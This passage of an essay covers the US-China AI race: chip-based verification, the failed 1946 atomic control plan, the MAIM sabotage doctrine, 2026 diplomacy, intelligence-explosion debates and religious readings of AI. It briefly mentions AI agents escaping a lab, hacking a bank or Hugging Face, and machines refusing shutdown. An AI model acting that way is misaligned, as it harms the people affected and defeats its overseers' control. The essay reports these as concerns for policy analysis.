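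1. Inspectors count the chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could register each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it from owner to owner. A chip can also help to prove where it is. A server sends it a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.
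2. They inspect the data centres. Satellites can find large ones by their power lines and cooling equipment. Inspectors then visit and compare the chips with the register. They don't have to examine every chip, because if the owner has tampered with 1 per cent of them, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.
3. Developers report large training runs, and inspectors check the reports. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would regularly save a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to see whether they got the same fingerprints.

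The number of chips also limits what a site could have trained in secret. In 2023 Biden required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, a rule Trump has since revoked. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 100,000 chips need 29 days for a run of that size, and 10,000 chips need more than nine months. An inspector who visits the smaller site every three months has a good chance of catching the run before it finishes.

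Companies have already sold millions of chips without any such register, and smugglers have moved some of them across borders. China is building its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well. Both governments would worry that the inspectors were spies. Shavit's method reduces that worry because a fingerprint doesn't reveal the model, but somebody still has to handle the training records.

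### Better algorithms need fewer chips

The most serious objection is that the computing power needed to build a dangerous system keeps falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 64 in four years. A system that now takes a month to train on 100,000 chips could then be trained in the same time on about 1,600, which are far easier to hide.

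If negotiators lowered the reporting threshold every year to keep up, it would fall 64-fold and eventually cover universities and ordinary businesses, which would multiply the number of sites to inspect. Counting training runs also misses part of the danger, because a developer can get more out of a finished model by running many copies or letting it work longer on each problem. An agreement would therefore do better to cover all large collections of chips, regardless of their stated use.

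Algorithms would probably improve more slowly under an agreement than they do now, contrary to what the objection assumes, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, which a limit on chips would also restrict. Nobody knows how much slower progress would be. If AI systems took over the research, a country might make the decisive discoveries within its legal allowance of chips. Counting chips could probably support an agreement for some years, but it would become less reliable over time, and each year of delay before signing would shorten the period in which it works.

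Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help by monitoring arms control agreements, and perhaps by allowing states to make promises they can't break. For example, a system could check a rival's training records, report only whether the rival broke the rules, and then erase all the data it had checked. No such system exists yet, and both sides would have to trust it.

### What went wrong in 1946

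Governments once tried to put atomic energy under international control before an arms race began. In March 1946 a group of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, produced a plan known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They thought inspections alone would fail, because a country that ran its own uranium mines and reactors could always divert some material to bombs. They proposed instead that an international authority own all the dangerous facilities. Any country running its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, and inspectors wouldn't have to guess what the mine was for.

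The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to block it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy all atomic bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it got no further in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

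The delegates failed because they couldn't agree on who would give up an advantage first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its work while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether Stalin was building any. He was, so he might have rejected any version of the deal. A deal over AI could fail the same way. China could ask the United States to lift its chip controls before inspectors entered Chinese data centres, and the United States could insist on the inspections first.

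One reason to be more hopeful today is that neither country has superintelligence, so an agreement would not require anyone to give it up, whereas in 1946 one side already had the atomic bomb. On the other hand, people in 1946 had seen photographs of Hiroshima. A leader today who thinks that superintelligence is science fiction has little reason to let foreign inspectors into the country.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

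*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of restraint that needs no treaty. A state close to building a superintelligence threatens its rivals with domination if it controls the machine, and everyone with disaster if it loses control, so the rivals have a reason to stop the project. They could begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting the training. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling with malicious software and, as a last resort, bomb the site. A state that expects such attacks won't try to build a superintelligence.

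Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the major powers, since data centres are large, fragile and easy to find. MAIM's defenders hope that it will keep the peace, because each side will see an attack coming and stop its project in time. Katzke and Futerman expect the fear that a rival will win to cause a war.

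The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak on detection. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, but under MAIM a state has to notice that a rival is close to superintelligence and act before the rival gets there. Satellites can show that a data centre is growing, but not that its researchers have found a much better algorithm. If an intelligence explosion took only a few weeks, a spy's report could easily arrive too late. A nervous government might also strike a project that was nowhere near superintelligence.

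Sabotage can also be hard to recognize, because large training runs often fail by themselves and a company may not know whether the cause was sabotage or a bug. Secret sabotage deters nobody if the victim thinks it was an accident, and a government that wrongly suspects sabotage may retaliate against a country that did nothing. A saboteur could avoid the confusion by claiming responsibility, but that would put the victim's government under pressure to retaliate.

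The worst problem is that small attacks may not be enough, and large ones could start a war. The Stuxnet cyberattack, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. An AI company could likewise restore a saved copy of its model and start again. Bombing the data centre would do more lasting damage, but it would also be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Trump made it more likely that the data centre would be on American soil when he said on 20 November 2026 that he would not let American companies build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The threat won't deter a president who doubts that China would bomb Texas over a training run.

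Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the powers to state in advance which kinds of sabotage they would use, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what goes on inside them. These measures would help, but they require governments to talk to one another and open their projects to inspection, so MAIM would need something close to the agreement it was meant to make unnecessary. Without such openness, the threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to bury its data centres and scatter its chips, which makes both sabotage and inspection harder.

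Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since warned more bluntly about losing control. In an essay of 22 November 2026, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of something 1,000 times smarter than they are. He urged researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

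### From New York to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI in 2026. They first met in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry treats the dialogue as part of the trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. This could be useful because the same officials can offer concessions on tariffs or chips in exchange for safety measures, but a quarrel over tariffs could also hold up the AI talks.

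After Trump met Xi in Washington later that week, the White House announced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and its incident channel. Berkowitz noted that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. Nobody outside the two governments knows, for instance, whether Washington would have to report an AI agent that escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese bank, or how soon.

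Trump had ruled out anything stronger before the summit started. He wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (full statement in Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). After the summit, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a post that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

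Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech in New York. He said it should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. But he added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced American chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Under any agreement, inspectors would need to know who rents chips, so the rule might one day help with verification. For now it restricts only China, which objected to it.

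Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day Bessent announced on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes two versions of the promise. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision the technology makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is far weaker, because a general could have kept it by approving the American attack on Iran as a whole, even if software had picked every target and nobody had checked them.

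Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Washington has not explained which of these it means. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. The agreement extends the idea behind the 2024 promise on nuclear launches to other military operations, but unlike that promise, it does not name the decisions it covers.

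Neither side accepted any limit on developing AI. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", Asianet Newsable reported in *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Back in Washington, he said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "whoever wins SI wins". The dialogue's next session was due on 27 November, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

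Modest steps like these have led to more before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and less than two months later they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because the three governments couldn't agree on the inspections a ban would have required. Negotiators on AI could also begin with what is easiest to see, the largest data centres and training runs. Comparing methods for testing AI systems would help as well, since two governments can't agree to stop dangerous systems if they measure danger differently.

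But in 1963 both governments wanted a treaty, and in 2026 the American government says it doesn't want one. Better inspections can help rivals who would like to stop but don't trust each other, the situation Katzke and Futerman describe, but they can't persuade a government that would rather win. China's preferences are harder to read. At the 2025 APEC summit, Xi promoted his proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set common rules (Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). In Shenzhen he told Trump that AI must always remain under human control. He has not publicly offered to cap China's computing power or its training runs. Perhaps he would refuse if Washington asked, but he doesn't have to answer as long as Washington rejects such limits for itself.

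## What it means to call the race apocalyptic

Critics who want governments to slow down often call the AI race apocalyptic. The word can stand for three separate claims:

- The race could cause a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or the extinction of humanity.
- Belief in the singularity repeats the pattern of religious stories in which this world ends and a better one replaces it.
- The race drives all societies to the same end, whatever they might have become by themselves.

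Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose two armies buy AI as ordinary equipment, and a false alarm sets off a war that kills twenty million people. That is a catastrophe, but nobody involved hoped for salvation, and most societies carry on in their own ways. Or a man might pay a company to freeze his brain until a superintelligence can copy it into a computer. His hope follows a religious pattern, but it endangers nobody else and changes no society's course. Or every tax office and school in the world might come to run on the same two or three AI models, until they all sort people and problems in the same way. Many ways of life would then have become one, without anyone dying or expecting heaven.

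So a critic who shows that technology executives talk like preachers hasn't shown that anyone is in danger.

### Is an intelligence explosion likely?

Rushed military software could start a war without superintelligence, so the danger of catastrophe doesn't depend entirely on the singularity. But in these arguments the worst outcome, human extinction, usually follows an intelligence explosion, and some of the people building AI say the explosion is close or has begun. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes two of them comparing it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. Musk said in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Altman said that June that "we are past the event horizon".

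The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons for doubt:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18.
2. Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
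3. A single bottleneck can hold everything up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't go any faster, the whole process is only ten times as fast.
4. Resources and the laws of physics set limits. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

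Curves that rise to infinity have misled forecasters before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population figures. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), their curve gave an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The curve fitted the past well, but population growth slowed, and Thorstad expects AI growth to slow too.

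Thorstad also finds little support for the proportionality thesis, on which Chalmers's argument relies. Chalmers points to Alan Turing, whose relatively small advantage over other people as a designer led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one success from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, can't show that such gains will continue.

Much of this concerns who has to prove what, and Thorstad wrote it before AI took over most of the programming at leading AI companies. Economists have since tried to measure the feedback loop itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any more researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1:

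- How much extra research effort speeds up the improvement of algorithms. They put this at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year.
- How much a better model adds to research effort. This is the number that nobody knows.
- How much better algorithms improve the model. They put this at about 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests.

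The missing number must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each further point on the index must make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is too high.

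They conclude that the loop can't yet sustain itself but is getting stronger. The 9 per cent is an average that includes early models, which barely helped, so the latest ones probably add more per point. They also expect any self-sustaining acceleration to come first in skills a machine can check by itself, such as coding and mathematics.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, agree that AI hasn't reached the threshold but are more alarmed. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They accept that ideas get harder to find, but historical data from three fields of AI research suggest that a growing workforce of automated researchers could more than make up for this. If nothing else slowed it, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year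 and a half of full automation. That assumption is very uncertain, because nobody knows whether experiments will need ever more chips or which tasks will be hard to automate. Some forecasters are less cautious. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the AI Futures Project, whose title says that the explosion will apparently happen in 2027 "after all".

Even if the loop does sustain itself, the curve of progress may never reach infinity, which a singularity in the strict sense requires. Chalmers's example reaches infinity only because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that, however large the gains in each round of improvement, the curve never reaches infinity unless the time needed for a round shrinks towards zero. Ord doubts that it can shrink that far. An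 AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but developing a better way to train models takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

Suppose that capability doubles in every round, and that the first round takes a year, the second six months, and each later round three months, the shortest time possible. Capability is then 2 times its starting level after one year, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. There is no singularity, but if a legislature needs two years to pass a law, much more capable machines will have replaced the ones the law was written for. Ord thinks growth of roughly this kind is more likely than a true singularity, and expects it to level off eventually.

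Ord still considers such fast growth dangerous, because one misaligned system could corrupt all its successors and a winner-takes-all outcome would be more likely. So doubts about the singularity don't remove the danger of a race, though they do make extinction harder to argue for. Thorstad points out that slower growth gives people time to react and competitors time to catch up, and that anyone who predicts extinction from less powerful machines has to explain how they would cause it. The fast growth Ord describes would remove most of that time, but it wouldn't explain how the machines would cause extinction, which is still the part of the case with the least evidence.

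### Heaven in a computer

The best-known comparison between AI and religious stories about the end of the world is by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) compares popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. It finds three features in both: alienation from this world, longing for a heavenly new one, and new bodies for the people who will live there. A later summary by Geraci and Robinson adds a universe divided in two. The ancient texts also treat the outcome as certain.

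| Feature | Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided universe | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | The faithful live under evil powers | People learn slowly and then die |
| A new world | God founds a kingdom without evil | Machine intelligence spreads through the universe, in what Moravec calls the "Mind Fire" |
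| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | People copy their minds into machines |
| Certainty | God has planned it | Accelerating progress makes it inevitable |

Kurzweil is a very close match. In a passage quoted by CTNS, a centre for theology and science, he describes minds "freed from the enclosure of our skulls". He expects them to merge with the superintelligence that people are creating. The theologian William Grassie, whom CTNS also quotes, calls the movement "a kind of secular religion".

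The religious pattern fits some founders of the singularity movement and some heads of AI companies, but it fits governments much less well, including the ministries that fund targeting software. Sacks defined victory as market share, Hegseth wanted software in the field within 30 days, and China's Five-Year Plan does not promise eternal life. Officials do divide the world into good and evil, with a rival power as the enemy, but that is common in wartime and doesn't depend on any theory about machines.

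The historian David Noble thought the pattern was much older. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997) he argued that from about the ninth century, Christian thinkers in Europe came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. He traced this hope through monks and early scientists to the engineers of nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. One of his examples, the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon, made an early version of the argument for racing when he urged the pope to support new inventions because the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christians expect before the end of the world, would use them too.

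Noble's history shows that a wish to undo the fall of Adam moved some inventors, but it can't show that technology needs such a faith. The Chinese invented printing, gunpowder and the compass without it. The head of DeepSeek also wants to build AGI, and that ambition has simpler explanations than medieval theology.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that the drive towards AGI comes from newer ideas. DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists the seven overlapping movements in their acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for instance, want to improve human beings through technology, and longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They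 argue that its racism and contempt for disabled people persist in the movement to build AGI, and that companies use words such as "safety" to avoid responsibility for present harm.

The historical connection is real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, also led the British Eugenics Society. But many people who work on AI are unaware of these ideas, as Globaia notes in a digest of the paper, and the bundle groups people who want AGI as fast as possible with people who want to ban it. The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the history. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of a machine that is supposed to do everything. That would avoid much of the danger of superintelligence, but it wouldn't prevent the harm that face recognition does, because matching faces is a defined task.

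### What the resemblance can explain

A belief can resemble religion and still be true. An astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit the earth next March is predicting the end of the world on a known date, and the way to check her claim is with a telescope. Likewise, the growth measurements of Cunningham and colleagues are better evidence about AI than any comparison with the Book of Revelation.

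In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci observes that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, but that Kurzweil and Moravec can at least point to real machines and past trends, which is more promising than a vision in the night. The record of failures is also weaker evidence than it looks against predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

The comparison is more useful for explaining how people behave. It suggests, for example, that believers will expect the great event soon enough to be saved by it. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) using 95 predictions of human-level AI, and found no sign that forecasters picked dates within their own lifetimes. However, more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were made, which is a good reason to distrust a date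 that isn't based on measurements.

It also helps to explain why people accept great damage on the way. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes stories in which upheaval has to come before a new Eden. Somebody who believes such a story can treat lost jobs or a dangerous race as part of the plan. Rivalry may also strengthen the belief. *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an extract in ThePrint from a later book by Geraci, links apocalyptic thinking to Europe's medieval encounters with Muslims, and links American anxieties to the conflict with the Soviet Union.

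Above all, the comparison explains how easily hope turns into dread. Thorstad recalls that in 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, called reaching the singularity as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life". Yudkowsky now argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and he wants governments to stop the work. He predicts the opposite outcome but has kept the rest of the story, including the sudden leap and the godlike machine. He may well have had good reasons for the change, but anyone who doubted the leap in 2001 has much the same grounds for doubting it now.

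### The Antichrist and the end of the world

People who want to stop AI use apocalyptic language, and so do their opponents. In September and October 2025, the investor Peter Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. Thiel co-founded Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System and ImmigrationOS, and was an early donor to Yudkowsky's research institute. In recordings obtained by The Washington Post, Thiel said that an Antichrist of the seventeenth or eighteenth century would have been an evil scientist, but that today's would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples.

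Thiel's argument can be made without belief in the devil. People are afraid of nuclear war, climate change and AI, and a leader who constantly talks about these dangers can offer peace and safety in exchange for power over the whole world. The offer is plausible because only a world government could stop a dangerous technology everywhere, but nobody could then escape that government or overthrow it. Thiel sees this as an apocalypse too, because all societies would come to the same end, and he fears it more than he fears AI.

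Thiel has a point about enforcement. Inspectors who can follow every advanced chip from factory to owner would hold a lot of power, and somebody would have to watch them. But states have agreed on limits before without creating a world government, as when they banned most nuclear tests in 1963. The race could also produce what Thiel fears. If the first country or company to build a superintelligence gained a decisive advantage, it could set up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. In an interview with Thiel in June 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat suggested that an Antichrist might use the surveillance and military technology Thiel was investing in. Thiel replied that he didn't think he was doing that.

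Warnings of extinction have come from inside the industry as well as outside it. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Altman and Amodei went on building more powerful systems. Their doing both could reflect hypocrisy, an attempt to advertise how powerful their products are, or a belief that a careful company should build such systems before a careless one does.

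When the end of the world is at stake, almost any measure can look reasonable. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, even at some risk of nuclear war. His conclusion follows if the danger is as certain as he thinks, but if the chance of extinction is 1 per cent and nobody can say whether bombing would reduce it, he is proposing to risk a war for a small and uncertain benefit.

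### The Vatican on idols and weapons

The Roman Catholic Church objects that people are putting their faith in the wrong thing. It expects an end of history itself, so it has no reason to reject a belief for being religious. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval, calls it idolatry to put something people have made in God's place. It says that AI could be more seductive than the idols in the Bible, which have mouths but cannot speak. According to the note, people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, and they end up enslaved to their own work.

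The same note mentions researchers' fear that AI weapons could threaten whole regions or humanity itself, and says this fear deserves attention. It also repeats Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The Vatican thus treats the danger as real while rejecting the hope of salvation by machine, which shows that the two claims are separate.

Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution with an 1891 encyclical on workers' rights. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Leo XIV criticized political and military leaders for avoiding responsibility by leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. He called this a betrayal of the humanist principles that protect every civilization. His objection applies to an officer who spends 20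 seconds approving a target, whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

### Hui against the end-time story

In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Yuk Hui (2023) argues that stories about the end of the world keep people from understanding what is really new about AI. He starts with a dispute between two German philosophers. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that modern philosophies of history are secular versions of eschatology, the religious teaching about the last things, with progress towards a goal replacing the second coming of Christ. Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that this explanation denies the modern age its own achievements. Hui raises the same objection to apocalyptic stories about AI.

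Hui identifies that novelty as feedback. A mechanical watch stops when one gear breaks, because each part only pushes the next, whereas a learning machine uses errors and accidents to correct itself. People who think of every machine as clockwork are unprepared for this, so they alternate between calling AI a fake human and fearing that it will replace humans. Technology companies encourage the fear by announcing the end of one job after another, which Hui calls a self-fulfilling prophecy.

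He concludes that the optimists who want endless acceleration and the pessimists who mourn human culture "meet in their projection of an apocalyptic end". Both imagine history as a single line with one destination, and differ only over whether to welcome it. He calls the singularity a myth, and a harmful one when people present it as the near future. He would suspend human-like stereotypes of machines instead of suspending AI development, and use technology to extend what people can do. He also wants technodiversity, meaning several ways of developing technology, each based on a different view of the world.

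Hui's explanation of the fear is too simple. He compares AI to trains and cars, which also frightened people at first and which few now worry about losing control of, but AI might design better AI, whereas cars can't design better cars. People can also be worried that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without mistaking those agents for humans. Hui contrasts correcting the stereotypes with pausing development until safety research catches up, but governments could do both.

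His criticism of the single destination is harder to dismiss, and it doesn't depend on what AI can do. A government that believes there is only one destination can only choose how fast to move towards it. Yet the countries in the race already use similar technology in different ways. European law bans most live face recognition by the police, China tests its chatbots for loyalty to socialist values, and Beijing's plans emphasize factories more than superintelligence. The pressure to become alike is strongest in war, where armies copy whatever beats them, and in exports, where smaller countries often have to choose between an American system and a Chinese one. Whether those differences amount to separate paths, or only to different speeds and rules on what Hui calls the global time-axis, depends on how much of a society's worldview its technology carries with it.

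## Kissinger and Hui on whether AI ends the Enlightenment

Hui developed this view of history partly while disputing Henry Kissinger's belief that AI was ending the Enlightenment. Hui argued that AI continues it, though he did not mean this as praise.

### The session Kissinger nearly skipped

In 2015 Kissinger almost skipped a conference session on AI because the subject lay outside his usual concerns. He stayed when the speaker began to describe a program that would soon challenge the champions of Go, a board game more complex than chess. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, his June 2018 article for The Atlantic, Kissinger recalled the speaker's claim that nobody could have programmed this skill in advance. The program had acquired it by playing countless games against itself and learning from its mistakes. By the time Kissinger wrote the article, the program, AlphaGo, had beaten the best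 human players. A later program, AlphaZero, had started with only the rules of chess and surpassed the chess masters after playing itself for a few hours. Kissinger wondered whether humanity might suffer the fate of the Incas, who could not understand the Spanish.

Kissinger traces the Enlightenment of his title to the printing press. In the fifteenth century the press helped people collect and compare evidence, and reason slowly replaced faith as the way they explained the world. Later generations looked to history and then to ideology. In each period people could still give one another reasons, which AlphaZero can't do for a move such as sacrificing a bishop.

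Kissinger had three worries about such machines:

1. They may do something nobody intended. Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to talk like a friendly 19-year-old, soon produced racist messages.
2. They may do what people intended and still change how people think. Go players wanted to win, but they also hoped to learn strategies for the rest of life. The program has only the first purpose.
3. They may reach the right answer without being able to explain it, so that people no longer understand the world they live in.

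The second worry looks weaker now than it did in 2018, at least for games. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the players made better decisions and tried more moves that nobody had made before.

Games are an easy case, though, because the result shows who was right. No such result shows whether a model is right to recommend prosecuting a defendant in Shanghai, or whether a computer was right to mark Dutch parents' benefit claims as risky. People in these cases need reasons, so Kissinger's third worry applies more to administration than to Go.

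Kissinger was wrong to claim that ordinary automation deals with means while AI "establishes its own objectives". AlphaZero's programmers chose its objective, which was to win. He took the claim back a year later in The Atlantic's *The Metamorphosis*, where he, Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher wrote that AI has no independently developed goals.

### From a warning to a national priority

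Kissinger thought the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas that a new technology then spread. He wrote that our time has reversed the order, producing "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy". He observed that other countries had made AI a major national project and the United States had not. He wanted the US government to make it a high priority and suggested a presidential commission of eminent thinkers.

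Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, asked why the end of the Enlightenment should be a reason for America to put AI research first. This isn't quite fair to Kissinger, who wanted the priority "above all" for relating AI to humanistic traditions, rather than for building faster machines. But he compared America's effort with that of other countries, and so presented the United States as falling behind even in thinking about AI.

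The tension is sharper in *The Metamorphosis* (August 2019), where Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher called the AI revolution "unstoppable" and wrote that attempts to halt it would "cede the future" to people with more courage. Someone who believes this can still warn about how a country builds AI, but can hardly object to its building AI at all. The three also expected AI to undermine arms control. A state that benefits from its rival's ignorance of its AI weapons would lose that advantage by describing them in negotiations.

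In August 2018, two months after Kissinger's article, Congress did create a commission, the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt later chaired. Nothing suggests that the article caused this, but Kissinger's call to reflect on AI came from the same small circle as the commission's call to win with it.

The three men developed the argument in a 2021 book, *The Age of AI*. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) summed up its warning as a challenge to the primacy that human reason has had since the Enlightenment. By May 2023 Kissinger sounded more alarmed. Fortune (2023) reported him saying "We may well wind up destroying ourselves" and adding that machines might soon be able to refuse to be shut off. It also compared his appeals to governments with his earlier campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons. In October 2023, a month before he died, he and the political scientist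 Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control*, which called on the United States and China to limit the dangers together, without telling the United States to hurry.

### Hui's argument

Hui read Kissinger as a pessimist about civilization. In his 2018 lecture *What Begins After the End of Enlightenment?*, from which the essay grew, Hui put Kissinger among the opponents of the Enlightenment. Kissinger's undergraduate thesis at Harvard dealt partly with Oswald Spengler, the German writer who thought that civilizations grow and die like organisms. In 1931 Spengler complained that Europeans had thrown away their greatest asset by teaching their technology to everyone else. He pointed to Japan, which had learned from Europe and then defeated Russia in 1904–05.

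Hui doesn't share Spengler's contempt for non-Europeans, but he takes the observation seriously. The technology that gave Europe power over other societies also gave those societies the means to compete with it. Laid out in steps, his argument runs:

1. Modern technology carried the Enlightenment's universal ideas around the world. Better ships, maps and weapons allowed European powers to colonize other continents, and European ideas of reason and progress came with them.
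2. Technology thereby placed all societies on one global time-axis, with European modernity as the measure. A country could now be "ahead" or "backward".
3. Non-Western powers have learned the technology and compete on the same axis, first Japan and now China.
4. They compete by accelerating, and because modern technology embodies the Enlightenment's kind of rationality, their acceleration continues the Enlightenment. Hui calls it "not a rupture, but the continuation".
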